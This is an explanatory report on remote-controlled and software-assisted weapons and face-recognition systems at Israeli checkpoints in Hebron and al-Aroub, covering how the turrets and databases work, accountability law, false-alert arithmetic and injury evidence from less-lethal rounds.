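# Automated and remote-controlled weapons at borders and occupied-territory checkpoints: oversight and accountability

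## What the weapons are and what accountability means

Armies and border forces in several countries mount camera-equipped weapons on towers, walls, fences and drones, and fire them remotely. Some shoot ordinary bullets, while others shoot tear gas, stun grenades or sponge-tipped rounds meant to drive people back. Software often helps find people in the camera image and keep the weapon aimed at them.

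A typical installation is a camera and a gun mounted on a tower above a checkpoint, with no soldier beside them. A soldier watching a screen in a guard post can select a resident walking towards the gate as a target and fire by pressing a button. The New Arab reported in *Israel installs remote-controlled weapons system at Hebron checkpoint, alarming Palestinians* (2022) that Israeli forces had put a weapon of this kind over the Shuhada Street checkpoint in Hebron, in the occupied West Bank, by late September 2022. If a round from such a tower destroys someone's eye, the soldier who pressed the button, the officer who wrote the orders, the engineers who built the tracking software and the officials who approved the purchase have all contributed to the injury. Accountability concerns which of them must explain the shot, to whom, and with what consequence.

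### Five steps from camera to shot

Using one of these weapons involves five steps. The first is detecting that something is there, the second is identifying who or what it is, and the third is tracking it, which means keeping the aim on it as it moves. The fourth is deciding to use force against it, and the fifth is firing. Asking who or what performs each step is more useful than relying on the labels "robotic", "automated" and "AI-powered", which news reports use more or less interchangeably.

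| Step | Remote control only | Remote control with automated functions | Autonomous weapon system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Operator, watching the cameras | Software may alert the operator | Sensors and software |
| Identify | Operator | Software may suggest; operator judges | Software, by matching a target profile |
| Track | Operator, by hand | Software | Software |
| Decide | Operator | Operator | Software, within limits that people set beforehand |
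| Fire | Operator | Operator gives the command; software may time the shot | Software |

A remote-controlled weapon station is a mounted weapon that an operator aims and fires from elsewhere, using cameras. An automated function is any step that software carries out while a person still decides whether to fire. An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without a further human decision once someone has switched it on.

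The middle column covers a wide range of weapons. Under the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems"* (2023), a weapon still counts as "semi-autonomous" if its software acquires, tracks and identifies potential targets, points them out to the operator, ranks the selected ones and times the shot, as long as an operator keeps control over the selection of targets. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, takes a similar position. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) states that "locking on" to a target that a person has already defined does not by itself make a weapon autonomous. Under either definition, a gun that follows a walking man unaided and chooses when to shoot him is not autonomous if a soldier chose the man.

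The American directive lets an operator select a "specific target group" as well as an individual target, and gives as examples a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. It is unclear how cohesive such a group must be, according to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an analysis in Just Security. That makes the phrase hard to apply to a crowd, such as thirty people pushing at a gate, some throwing stones and some trying to leave.

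The person who activates an autonomous weapon does not know specifically whom or what it will strike, or exactly when and where, as Neil Davison, an adviser at the ICRC, explains in *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*. Sensors pick up heat, shape or movement, software compares the reading with a general target profile, and a match triggers the attack. The weapon is still autonomous if a commander can turn it off. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, gives the example of a sentry gun that can be turned off but, while it is on, selects its own targets by firing at anything that moves in a set area.

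Many writers prefer to ask whether a human is "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, but they use these terms inconsistently. *Warfare* describes a self-aiming rifle that times its own shot as "on the loop", although the rifle works only after a person has selected the target. Just Security matches "in the loop" with the Pentagon's semi-autonomous class, which would include that rifle.

Sources also disagree about whether a weapon is autonomous if it can act alone but its users don't allow it to. According to Just Security, the American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as able to run a whole mission under an operator's supervision. In a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive indicated that the operator must still approve each engagement. Just Security treats the choice to let a weapon act alone as part of what makes it autonomous. A United Nations expert group has leaned the other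 way. Its chair recorded in September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, that the group's working characterization depends on what a system "is capable of", whatever its purpose or primary function. The difference matters at a checkpoint because, if only an order or a software setting requires a soldier's approval, a commander could remove that requirement without the people passing through noticing.

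Most of the weapons that journalists and researchers have documented at checkpoints belong in the table's middle column, remote control with automated functions. Michal Mor, chief executive of Smart Shooter, the Israeli company that built the West Bank turrets, told the Associated Press that a person must select both the target and the munition. In the same report, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank*, Mor said the turret can lock onto a particular part of a person's body and fires only after algorithms have assessed factors such as wind speed and distance. If the seller's description is right, software tracks the target and helps determine when the turret fires, while the soldier chooses the target and munition.

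Autonomous weapons, by contrast, are mostly used away from borders and checkpoints. The ICRC finds that armies typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, though it also counts landmines as a crude form of autonomous weapon. Accountability for a wrongful shot at a checkpoint is therefore already a problem with weapons fired by a human operator, and a rule that applied only to weapons without an operator would not address it.

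### Less-lethal weapons

A less-lethal weapon is meant to disperse or stop people with a lower risk of death or serious injury than a firearm. Examples include tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. Armies often call these weapons "non-lethal", a word that UN Human Rights avoids in its *United Nations Human Rights Guidance on Less-Lethal Weapons in Law Enforcement* (2019) because any weapon can kill. Under the guidance, police should generally fire rubber, plastic and similar impact rounds only at the lower abdomen or legs of a violent person, and only to meet an imminent threat of injury. The rounds should land within a 10-centimetre-wide circle around the point of aim. A hit to the head can fracture the skull, blind or kill, and firing from an elevated position, such as a tower, makes head hits more likely. Sponge-tipped bullets have caused serious injuries in the West Bank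 and Israel, according to a Haaretz report that AURDIP, a French academics' association, republished as *Israeli Army Installs Remote-control Crowd Dispersal System at Hebron Flashpoint*.

### Oversight, accountability and responsibility

Oversight means the checks before and during the use of a weapon. These include reviewing whether the weapon is lawful, testing it, training its operators, and writing open-fire rules for when they may shoot. A superior may also watch the same picture as the operator. Accountability comes after the shot and means explaining what happened, punishing anyone who broke the law, and providing redress to the person hurt or their family.

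The UN guidance on less-lethal weapons covers both oversight and accountability. States must carry out a legal review before buying a weapon, and testing should be independent of the manufacturer. For accountability, officials should report every death or injury, even those that look lawful, to a judicial or other competent authority, which must be able to investigate independently. Where the evidence points to an unlawful injury, the state should prosecute. Victims have a right to a remedy, which may mean money, rehabilitation or a guarantee that it will not happen again.

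In practice, oversight and accountability depend on each other, because accountability requires records that oversight produces. An investigator who wants to know why an operator fired needs the video, the log of what the software marked and the orders that applied that day. Remote-controlled weapons should make it easy to record the video, since a camera is part of the weapon, but people outside the force may never see the recording.

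Responsibility also has two senses, legal and moral. A person is legally responsible when a court or another authority can attach a consequence to the act under an existing rule. This usually requires proof of what the person did and, in criminal law, of a guilty state of mind. A person is morally responsible when they deserve blame. Either kind of responsibility can exist without the other. An engineer who knew that the tracking drifted from one person to another in a crowd, and said nothing, may deserve blame even if no criminal statute covers that silence. A state may owe compensation for an accident that was no individual's fault.

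A machine cannot be held accountable. The International Committee of the Red Cross says that, under the law of armed conflict, humans must judge whether an attack is lawful, remain accountable for that judgement and not hand it to a machine. Some scholars fear a "responsibility gap", in which software contributes to a wrong but no person meets the conditions for blame. This fear is strongest for autonomous weapons. When a weapon has an operator, at least one person could be held responsible, but there is a risk that the most junior person involved will take all the blame.

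### Checkpoints, border zones and occupied territory

A checkpoint is a post where soldiers or police stop people, check who they are and decide whether they may pass. It can be at a border or far inside a territory, on a road that residents use for everyday errands. A border zone is the strip of land along a border, or along a fence or ceasefire line that serves as one, where security forces limit who may approach.

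The Hague Regulations of 1907, quoted in the ICRC's *Occupation and international humanitarian law*, define territory as occupied when it is "actually placed under the authority of the hostile army". This is a question of fact, regardless of whether the occupation is lawful or what the occupier calls it. Lawyers disagree about how much control is enough. Under one reading, the law of occupation applies as soon as foreign troops exercise some authority over a place. Several military manuals adopt a narrower reading, under which it applies only once the army has enough authority to carry out all of an occupier's duties.

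The occupier gains no sovereignty. It must restore and maintain public order and safety as far as possible, and use the means it has to provide food and medical care. In return, as the ICRC's *Contemporary challenges to IHL* explains, the law allows it to protect its own security, including by constraining the population when necessary. Checkpoints are an everyday example of such constraints.

The law of occupation does not give people a vote over the army that governs them. In Hebron, Israeli settlers who live on Shuhada Street can vote in Israeli elections, but their Palestinian neighbours cannot. People facing weapons at international borders also mostly lack a vote, because they are mostly foreigners, such as migrants or residents of the country on the other side. When police blind a demonstrator in a capital city, voters can punish the government that sent the police. People under a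 checkpoint tower mostly cannot do this, so accountability depends more on the force's own lawyers and prosecutors, on courts, and on outsiders such as UN investigators and journalists.

### Why states want them, and what worries critics

The first reason states give is the safety of their own soldiers. An operator in a guard post is out of range of most stones and firebombs. The second is accuracy. The Israeli military told the Associated Press that its system lets soldiers aim at "less sensitive" parts of the body, spares bystanders, makes inaccurate fire less likely and improves supervision of the soldiers. Paul Scharre, a former U.S. Army sniper now at a Washington think tank, agreed in the same report that automated systems could reduce violence because they have better aim and no emotion. These systems also need fewer troops. Anduril, for example, advertises teams of drones under a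 single human operator.

A further argument for a weapon that logs every shot is that it leaves a record even when soldiers would not report one another. *Warfare* cites research in which up to 45 per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of Marines would not report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. This is a serious argument for such a weapon, but only where somebody independent can read the log.

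But remote force has gone wrong. The International Network of Civil Liberties Organizations (INCLO) and Physicians for Human Rights recall that a UN inquiry into the 2018 Gaza protests found that a drone had dropped tear gas onto a clearly marked field hospital. Precision depends as much on what the operator sees and chooses as on the aiming. Issa Amro, a Palestinian activist in Hebron, told the Associated Press that residents fear someone might misuse or hack the weapon with nobody held to account, and that they are angry at serving, as they see it, as test subjects for Israeli companies. Omar Shakir of Human Rights Watch spoke of "digital dehumanization".

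Scharre worried that, without international norms, such systems would eventually carry deadly ammunition. This would require little technical change, since Smart Shooter says its fire-control systems increase the "accuracy, lethality, and situational awareness" of small arms. Other forces already had lethal systems. According to the same report, American forces had used remote-controlled guns in Iraq, and such guns were also in use on South Korea's border with the North.

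Supporters of the accuracy argument tend to overlook that better aim does not settle whether the soldier should have fired at all. Distance affects that judgement in two ways. An operator out of reach has time to wait, to warn and to look again, which may be the best argument for the weapon. But the same operator cannot easily talk to the person on the screen or make an arrest. One reason UN Human Rights gives for special constraints on remote force in police work is that it substantially reduces the chance to assess a situation and resolve it without violence. The operator's safety also weakens the usual justification for shooting, because law-enforcement rules allow firearms only against an imminent threat to life or of serious injury, and a soldier behind a screen can seldom claim to be the one under threat.

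## How people are identified and flagged at checkpoints

In parts of the West Bank, the Israeli army uses face recognition to identify people at checkpoints. Software turns a photograph of a face into a set of measurements and compares them with measurements from stored photographs. A one-to-one comparison checks the face against a single record, as an airport passport gate does. A one-to-many search checks it against everyone in a database, so it can identify a person who has shown no document.

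Since 2019, kiosks at the main crossings from the West Bank into Israel have scanned Palestinians' identity cards and faces to check for entry permits (The Washington Post, 2021). Daniel Estrin of NPR, the US public radio network, watched labourers at one crossing look into a small camera and walk through. At checkpoints inside the Palestinian city of Hebron, cameras scan faces for a match before people hand over their cards.

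The main source on the Hebron system is Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* (2023). Amnesty's researchers visited Hebron and East Jerusalem in May and June 2022 and interviewed 21 people, seven of them in Hebron. They counted at least 24 cameras and other sensors at Checkpoint 56, on Shuhada Street. Amnesty relied on testimonies collected by Breaking the Silence, an Israeli veterans' group opposed to the occupation, for what soldiers see on their screens. A commander stationed in Hebron described the checkpoint system, and two other soldiers independently corroborated the account.

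This evidence has limits. Amnesty did not fully survey the cameras in Hebron, because it feared for its staff's safety, and could not establish which company supplied the software. It decided not to approach Israeli officials during the research, and the government had not answered its letter of 19 April 2023 by publication. But residents' accounts agree with the soldiers' on the main point. Two residents told Amnesty that soldiers at the checkpoint had known who they were before seeing any papers.

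### Wolf Pack and the Blue Wolf app

Soldiers call the underlying database Wolf Pack. A former soldier told The Washington Post that it holds a profile of virtually every Palestinian in the West Bank, with photographs, family history, education and a security rating. According to Amnesty International, it also records permits, licence plates and whether the person is wanted by the Israeli authorities. The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, shares control of the information and helps decide whom soldiers should arrest.

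A lieutenant in the Civil Administration, the military body that handles Palestinians' civil affairs, told Breaking the Silence in testimony from 2021 that checking these records used to take 20 to 30 minutes. Soldiers called their company's operations room, which asked the brigade, which asked the district liaison office.

Blue Wolf, a smartphone app, replaced those calls. The soldier scans the barcode on a Palestinian's smartcard or, if the person carries only an ordinary identity card, scans their face. The lieutenant said the app then shows whether the person has movement restrictions or permits, and little else. The Post, citing five soldiers and a screenshot, described a simpler display that flashes red for immediate arrest, yellow for detention and green for free passage. Breaking the Silence counted four possible results, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Israel Using Facial Recognition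 Surveillance in Palestinian City*.

Soldiers on patrol photographed and enrolled many people whom they did not suspect of anything. One former soldier told the Post that his unit had to take at least 1,500 photographs a week. Units competed for prizes such as a night off. Children tended to pose, while older women often resisted. A soldier who had photographed people against their will described the experience as traumatic.

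### Red Wolf at the turnstile

Red Wolf does the same job with fixed cameras. The soldier whose testimony Breaking the Silence published, which Amnesty dates to 2020, described the sequence:

1. About ten cameras photograph people as they enter the checkpoint, and the software looks for a match.
2. If it knows the face, the person's status appears on the soldier's computer before they reach the soldier.
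3. If it does not, the soldier types in the number on the person's identity card and can attach the new photograph to that record. After enough visits the software recognises the face unaided.
4. On green, the soldier carries out a security check and presses a button to open the turnstile. On yellow, which means "unidentified", the soldier phones the district liaison office for instructions. On red, the soldier locks the whole turnstile and calls for someone to make an arrest.

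Software identifies people, but a soldier still opens or locks the gate. In practice, soldiers usually go by the colour it shows. One soldier recalled seeing almost nothing but green, except for people without identity cards, whom soldiers turned back. The soldier had never seen a red alert and said this was because wanted people took other routes. If that was typical, Red Wolf caught few fugitives at that turnstile and mainly recorded everyone else's movements.

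Accounts disagree about what a yellow result means. The Post reports that it means "detain" on Blue Wolf, while the soldier says it means "unidentified" on Red Wolf. The Seattle Times' *Facial recognition powers 'automated apartheid' in Israel, report says* reports that yellow on Red Wolf means soldiers should stop the person for questioning. The software may have changed, or the reports may have confused the two systems. If yellow does mean something different on each system, a soldier used to the phone app could treat an unidentified resident at the turnstile as a suspect.

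Eyad, a Hebron resident, told Amnesty International that soldiers can say a person's name is not in the database and refuse to let them through to their own house. Jewish settlers use other roads and do not have to pass these checkpoints.

The soldier's battalion also competed over who could enter the most new names at the turnstile. This gave soldiers a reason to work fast but not to check that each face was matched to the right card, and a wrong match would cause errors in every later search that used the record.

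Amnesty considers it highly likely that Red Wolf draws on Wolf Pack, because the two display similar information. Neither the army nor any document has confirmed this inference.

The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*, from November 2026, summarises a Guardian investigation based on leaked documents and military sources. An army department called Rolling Stone reportedly keeps a large database of photographs of Palestinians from Gaza and the West Bank. Early in the Gaza war, it reportedly sent 3.5 million of them to an Amazon data centre near Tel Aviv to use the company's face-recognition service. Amazon said it had no "visibility" into what customers run on its servers, and the army declined to discuss its contracts. The article mentions no connection between Rolling Stone and Wolf Pack, but it reports that soldiers still routinely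 scan faces at West Bank checkpoints.

Palestinians also face more barriers than before. The United Nations had documented 925 obstacles in the West Bank by the end of 2025, including checkpoints, gates and roadblocks, according to The World's *Palestinians in the West Bank struggle to get around more and more* (2026).

### The army's reasons and residents' accounts

The army does not discuss its face-recognition systems in detail. It told The Washington Post that its "routine security operations" were part of the fight against terrorism and efforts to improve Palestinians' quality of life. In a 2023 statement carried by The Seattle Times, it said it tries hard to minimise harm to Palestinians' routine. The threat it cites is real, as Palestinian attackers had killed 19 Israelis that year by the time of that report. Israeli forces had killed at least 100 Palestinians over the same period.

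For residents, the best argument for the technology is speed, and the lieutenant's testimony supports it. At Gush Etzion Junction, where the lieutenant counted three attempted stabbings in three months, a Palestinian was walking from a supermarket to a traffic circle to get a ride. A platoon commander aimed a weapon at him, shouted at him not to move, and held him there while waiting for clearance, because the officer had no phone with Blue Wolf. With the app, the check might have taken seconds. Amnesty draws a different lesson, that Palestinians must accept either surveillance or the threat of violence. Both readings are fair. The app would have shortened the wait, but the man would still have needed clearance to be on that road.

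Residents say they have lost privacy well beyond the checkpoint. Yaser Abu Markhyah told the Post that his six-year-old daughter dropped a teaspoon from the family's roof deck, and that soldiers soon came to say he would be cited for throwing stones. Umm Nasser, who lives above another Hebron checkpoint, told AFP that she had covered the cameras near her home with wood and fabric, but that the army removed the covers every time. Shai Cohen, a 23-year-old settler, told AFP that the cameras help settlers feel safe. In the same AFP report, carried by TRT World, Issa Amro, the Hebron activist who objected to the remote-controlled turret, said that soldiers know he is "red" in the system before he reaches them.

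An activist with the Hebron group Youth Against Settlements told Amnesty that soldiers' behaviour changes once they have scanned a face. The activist said that during a tour in June 2022, a soldier scanned the guide's face, then handcuffed the guide, took them into an abandoned house and threatened to kill them. This is one person's account, and it does not establish what the soldier's phone displayed. But it describes the most important danger for the use of force, that a soldier may become more hostile because of what a screen shows rather than anything the person has done.

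### Why most alerts can be false

Even accurate software can produce mostly false alerts when it searches a very large group for very few people. The figures in this example are illustrative and are not measurements of Red Wolf.

Suppose people cross a checkpoint 5,000 times a day, and one of those crossings is by a wanted person. The software detects a wanted person 99% of the time. For anyone else, it has a 0.1% chance of wrongly reporting a match with somebody on the wanted list.

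- True alerts per day: 1 × 0.99 = 0.99
- False alerts per day: 4,999 × 0.001 = 4.999, or about five
- Share of alerts that are true: 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 4.999) = 0.165, or about one in six

The software correctly clears 99.9% of innocent people, but about five of every six people it flags are innocent because innocent people far outnumber wanted people. If a wanted person came through only once a month, there would be about 150 false alerts for each true one.

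A longer wanted list produces more false alerts, even if the software stays the same. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different faces once in a million comparisons. If the list has 1,000 names, each innocent person is compared with 1,000 faces, and their chance of a false alert is about 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000, which is again 0.1%. The errors would not fall evenly, since a resident who looks like a wanted man might set off the same alert every morning.

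The Red Wolf soldier's testimony suggests that this example overstates the number of false alerts at that turnstile. The soldier reported never seeing a red alert, but would have seen them often if there had been five false ones a day. Perhaps fewer people passed through, the typed card numbers corrected the cameras' mistakes, or the software was more accurate than in the example.

Whistleblowers have testified that face-scanning systems at checkpoints in Gaza mistakenly flagged civilians as wanted Hamas militants, and that soldiers wrongly arrested and interrogated them, according to the Lieber Institute at West Point, the American military academy. Those were wartime systems in a different territory, and the testimonies include no error rate that could be applied to Hebron.

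The harm from a false alert depends on how soldiers respond. Most mistakes end in a delay if soldiers lock the turnstile and compare the person with the photograph on their card. But if they raise their rifles at every red light, then in the example they aim at five innocent people for each wanted one. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output over other evidence, makes it harder for soldiers to treat an alert as having only a one-in-six chance of being correct. More accurate software would frighten fewer bystanders, but a red light would still not justify shooting. Law-enforcement rules require an imminent threat, and the fact that the authorities want to arrest someone is not in itself such a threat.

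### Whether the databases choose targets for weapons

None of these accounts shows a weapon using data from Blue Wolf, Red Wolf or Wolf Pack to select targets. AFP's report describes both the apps and the remote-controlled turret in Hebron but reports no link between them. Outsiders cannot rule out a link because the army does not comment on its capabilities.

The closest evidence comes from the war in Gaza. The Intercept (2024), citing The New York Times, reported that an Israeli official said face search in Google Photos had helped the army compile a "hit list" of alleged participants in the 7 October 2023 attack. Military sources quoted by Responsible Statecraft said that information stored in Amazon's cloud had, on rare occasions, helped confirm airstrikes meant to kill particular people. In both cases data about people informed decisions to attack them, but neither involved the Hebron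 databases or a weapon at a checkpoint.

A checkpoint flag could reach a turret's operator without any software link. A soldier who sees a red light at the turnstile could radio a description of the person to the operator, who would then already be suspicious when watching them. No source documents such a call. An investigator would have to look for it in the radio traffic, since the weapon's log would not contain it.

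### What a wrongly flagged person can do

A flag can be wrong in two ways, which need different remedies. The software may mistake one person for another, an error that a soldier who takes the time to check an identity card can usually correct. Or it may identify the right person but display a record that is false or out of date, in which case the card only confirms the match. Adel, a rights defender in East Jerusalem who used a pseudonym, told AFP that soldiers at a checkpoint had brought up an arrest from several years earlier, although the courts had cleared him.

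A soldier at a checkpoint can do little about a bad record. According to the lieutenant, the newer apps show which body ordered a restriction (the Shin Bet, the police or the army's operations branch) but not why. The soldier can phone the liaison office to ask whether to let the person pass, but cannot tell the person what they supposedly did.

People also cannot challenge a record they do not know exists. One former soldier and four residents told the Post that the army had introduced the monitoring in Hebron without telling the population. Umm Nasser said that soldiers once took her household's identity cards, said the cards were for a face-recognition system, and never mentioned it again. The Youth Against Settlements activist told Amnesty that residents do not know what information soldiers hold about them, have no vote over who uses it, and cannot go to court to change the rules.

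The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which Israel has ratified, forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy. According to Amnesty, this means that a public law must specify who may authorise surveillance, on what grounds and for how long, and must give people a remedy. Israel has argued that its human rights treaties do not bind it in the occupied territories, but the International Court of Justice and UN treaty bodies have rejected this position. Even if the covenant applies, it does not create an office where residents can have their records corrected.

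Domestic data-protection law would be the more practical route, but it is unclear from the accounts from Hebron whether it gives Palestinians any right to see or correct an army file. Inside Israel, the government's privacy agency opposed a police plan for face-recognition cameras in public places, and the Post found that Israel applies different standards in the occupied territories. The European Union's AI Act, which limits police use of live face recognition in public, does not bind the Israeli army in those territories. Roni Pelli, a lawyer with the Association for Civil Rights in Israel, called the Hebron programme a severe violation of basic rights and said the military must stop it immediately, but soldiers continued to use it.

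## The remote-controlled turrets in Hebron and al-Aroub

In September 2022 the Israeli army installed a remote-controlled turret above Shuhada Street in Hebron. The turret fires less-lethal rounds. By early October two more stood over al-Aroub, a crowded refugee camp in the southern West Bank.

Smart Shooter, which built the turrets at both sites, did not advertise the Hebron model on its website, according to Vice's *Israel Deploys AI-Powered Turret in the West Bank*. It advertised two other turrets there, both designed to carry an assault rifle. Any account of how the West Bank turrets work therefore relies on information about these related products and on what Michal Mor, the company's chief executive, told journalists.

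### How a Smart Shooter station works

Smart Shooter unveiled its remote-controlled weapon station, the SMASH Hopper, in July 2020. It is a motorised mount for an assault rifle, with day and night cameras, and weighs about 15 kilograms. Lappin reported in *Smart Shooter announces lightweight remote weapon station* that the Hopper can connect by cable or wirelessly to a command network, through which it exchanges targets with other sensors and weapons.

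According to Smart Shooter's sales brochure *SMASH HOPPER* (2024), the station scans an area and detects possible targets by itself, whether people, vehicles or small drones. Nothing in the brochure suggests that the software can tell someone throwing a stone from someone carrying shopping.

The operator chooses a target and presses a button to lock on. The software then tracks that person across camera images, predicts their movement and keeps the weapon on them. When the operator pulls the trigger, the weapon may not fire immediately. The software calculates the aim from factors such as distance, wind and the target's speed, and releases the shot when the weapon is lined up. Smart Shooter's web page for buyers, *It's not a standard rifle Optic*, describes this last step as "pull the trigger, and SMASH will do the rest".

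Reports describe the company's rifle sight, from the same product family, in more detail. The shooter holds the trigger down and the computer releases the shot once the aim is right, according to Defense Review. SlashGear's *These High-Tech 'Smart Scopes' Could Be America's Best Answer To Enemy Drones* reports that the sight prevents the rifle from firing until then, although the shooter can switch this mode off and fire at will.

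If the turrets work the same way, the operator pulls the trigger to authorize a shot, and the software determines when the gun fires. If the person on the screen drops a stone or raises their hands before then, the operator has to notice and release the trigger to stop the shot. The brochures do not specify how long this delay lasts.

The 2024 brochure and its successor, Smart Shooter's *SMASH HOPPER 5000* (2026), both list a "dual-mode target engagement cycle: Automatic & Manual" without explaining it. The phrase may refer to the choice the rifle sight offers between letting the software time the shot and firing directly. It is unclear from the phrase whether the station can choose its own targets.

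| Step | Who or what performs it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Scan and detect | Software | Misses a child behind a parked car, so the operator thinks the line of fire is clear |
| Choose the target and the munition | Operator | Picks the wrong person, or fires gas into a narrow street full of bystanders |
| Lock on and track | Operator locks; software tracks | The lock jumps to someone else when two people cross in the picture |
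| Command to fire | Operator | Acts on a blurred or delayed picture |
| Time the shot | Software | Releases the round just as someone steps in front of the target |
| Carry commands and video | Cable or wireless link | Drops out after the command, or lets an intruder watch, steer or fire |

None of the reports on the West Bank turrets documents a failure of this kind. A weapon built this way can have these weaknesses, and some matter more with less-lethal rounds than with the rifle bullets Smart Shooter designed the Hopper to fire.

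A sponge-tipped round is much slower than a rifle bullet, so people have more time to move before it hits. A round averaging 80 metres a second would take half a second to reach a man 40 metres away, and in that time a man walking at 1.5 metres a second moves 75 centimetres. The software can allow for a steady walk, but it cannot predict that he will stop or that a child will run out in front of him. If the turret aims at his thighs and he bends down to pick something up, the round may hit his head.

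A designer can make a weapon stop as soon as it loses contact with the operator. The brochures do not describe whether Smart Shooter's stations do this, or what happens to a shot that the operator has authorised but the software has not yet released. Company sources told Lappin that hardware and software safeguards against intrusion ensure that only the operator can fire. Lappin cites no outside security test to support this.

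### The 2022 deployments

The army installed the Hebron turret at the end of Shuhada Street, where Palestinians and soldiers had clashed several times before. Israel National News, citing Haaretz, reported that soldiers controlled it from off-site. The Haaretz report that AURDIP republished described a pilot. An army spokesman said that the force was "examining the possibility" of using remote-controlled systems for approved methods of crowd dispersal, and that this did not include live gunfire. (Haaretz added that the army already had a system for firing live ammunition from a distance in Gaza.)

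Haaretz first reported that the turret could fire stun grenades, tear gas and sponge-tipped bullets. After publication, the army clarified that it would use only sponge-tipped bullets during the pilot. ZNetwork, a left-wing website, wrote that the army now described the device as "only capable" of firing these bullets, which is a different claim. If the turret can fire tear gas but the army has decided not to use it, a commander can reverse that decision.

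Haaretz had reported that Hebron was the only site in the West Bank, but the Associated Press photographed the twin turrets at al-Aroub on 6 October 2022, so the army probably installed them after the Haaretz report. In the Associated Press report, carried by the Los Angeles Times, the army said that it was still testing the system and that the system fired only "nonlethal" weapons such as sponge-tipped bullets and tear gas. In *Israel deploys AI-powered robot guns that can track targets*, a report for the broadcaster Euronews, Min also listed stun grenades, citing the army.

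News reports also differ slightly on the date of the Hebron installation. The Associated Press reported in November that it had happened about a month earlier, but Haaretz had already reported it in September.

Mor, describing the weapon's use against armed attackers, told Euronews that "usually, the terrorist will be inside a civilian environment" and that the system lets the soldier make sure the target is legitimate. The Associated Press reported that the people in front of the turrets at al-Aroub were mostly young protesters throwing stones and firebombs. Firebombs can kill, but a crowd in which some people throw things, some shout and some are on their way home is harder to sort into legitimate targets and bystanders than Mor's example suggests.

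Residents of al-Aroub told the Associated Press that the turrets fire without warning and have repeatedly covered the hillside camp in gas. Kamel Abu Hishesh, a 19-year-old student, described clashes almost every night, with soldiers storming the camp while the turret fired gas up and down the hill. He told Euronews that the canisters could reach the far end of the camp, and that he had videos. Hussein al-Muzyeen, a shopkeeper, said people had learned to keep their doors and windows shut.

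This testimony comes from a few people, and neither news report includes a count of the rounds fired. The residents' main claim, that the turrets fired tear gas over the camp, is consistent with the army's list of munitions. Their claim about warnings is harder to check because the army did not publish the rules on when an operator must warn, and neither report mentions whether the turrets have a loudspeaker.

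### Whether the turrets fire by themselves

Abu Hishesh and Mor both describe a person choosing the target. Mor said that customers "always have a man in the loop" to make that decision. Abu Hishesh seemed to contradict this when he told Euronews that the turret "fires by itself without any difficulty from the soldier", but he then said that the soldier, on spotting a young boy, "presses a button or something" and the turret fires.

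The two descriptions can both be true if the software times the shot. A resident on the street sees a turret turn and fire with no soldier beside it, perhaps a moment after someone inside the tower last touched a control.

Other accounts described the system as autonomous. OECD's *Israel Deploys AI-Controlled Machine Gun at Hebron Checkpoint* (2022), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, states that it "autonomously tracks and fires at targets", and Euronews used the phrase "autonomous guns". But none of the news reports describes a case in which software chose whom to shoot, so the database entry is misleading if read alone.

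On the available evidence, these were remote-controlled weapon stations with automated functions. That conclusion rests heavily on statements by the army and the seller, who both have an interest in saying that a human decides whether to fire. An independent inspection of the controls or the firing logs could confirm it, but none of the reports describes one.

### Injuries from sponge-tipped bullets and tear gas

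No medical study covers injuries from these turrets. The studies below concern weapons that police and soldiers fired by hand, but they are evidence of the injuries the munitions can cause, however they are aimed.

Doctors call rubber bullets, sponge-tipped bullets, bean bags and similar rounds "kinetic impact projectiles". *Death, injury and disability from kinetic impact projectiles in crowd-control settings*, by Haar, Iacopino and colleagues, reviewed the literature published between 1990 and mid-2017. *Lethal in Disguise 2* (2022), by INCLO and Physicians for Human Rights, added studies from 2016 to 2021. Another review, *Health impacts of chemical irritants used for crowd control*, covered tear gas and pepper spray from 1990 to early 2015.

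| Review | Studies | People injured or killed | Deaths | Permanent disability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haar and colleagues: impact projectiles | 26 | 1,984 | 53 | 300 |
| INCLO and Physicians for Human Rights: impact projectiles, newer studies | 19 | 2,190 | 12 | 945 |
| *Health impacts of chemical irritants*: tear gas and pepper spray | 31 | 5,131 | 2 | 58 |

Together, the two projectile reviews cover 4,174 people, of whom 65 died and at least 1,245 suffered permanent injury. Nobody knows how many rounds missed or left only a bruise, so these figures don't give rates per shot. People who never reached a hospital rarely enter the medical literature, so the true number of injuries is higher, but the share of hits that kill or disable is probably lower than the table suggests.

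The totals also mix very different weapons. Metal projectiles caused all 12 of the newer deaths. Rounds that scatter many projectiles caused 82% of the newer casualties, most of them from metal birdshot in Indian-controlled Kashmir. A sponge-tipped round is a single projectile with a hard plastic body and a foam nose that should collapse on impact, and it is less dangerous than birdshot.

Sponge-tipped bullets can still blind and kill. In July 2014, Israeli police in East Jerusalem began using a black type that the Association for Civil Rights in Israel (ACRI) described as twice as hard and heavy as the earlier one. ACRI's *Injuries caused by sponge bullets in East Jerusalem* (2016) reported that the association had collected 30 testimonies from injured people by February 2016. More than 12 residents had lost an eye, about half of them children, and a 16-year-old boy, Muhammad Sunqrat, had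 died. An AFP report in the Gulf Times, *Israeli sponge bullets leave painful legacy*, put the number who had lost an eye at 14 and said most of the wounded had head injuries.

A rights group gathered these cases from people who came forward, so they cannot show how often a hit causes serious harm, but they do show that rules on aiming had not prevented head injuries. Police guidelines told officers to fire at the lower body and not at children, according to *Sponge-tipped bullet fired by Israeli forces blinds boy in left eye*, a report by the Palestinian section of Defense for Children International (DCIP). DCIP also reported that a sponge-tipped bullet to the chest killed 10-year-old Muhyee Tabakhi in the West Bank town of al-Ram.

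In May 2015, +972 Magazine reported that the army planned to use a similar round against Palestinians in the West Bank. The reports on the turrets do not identify the type of sponge-tipped bullet they fire.

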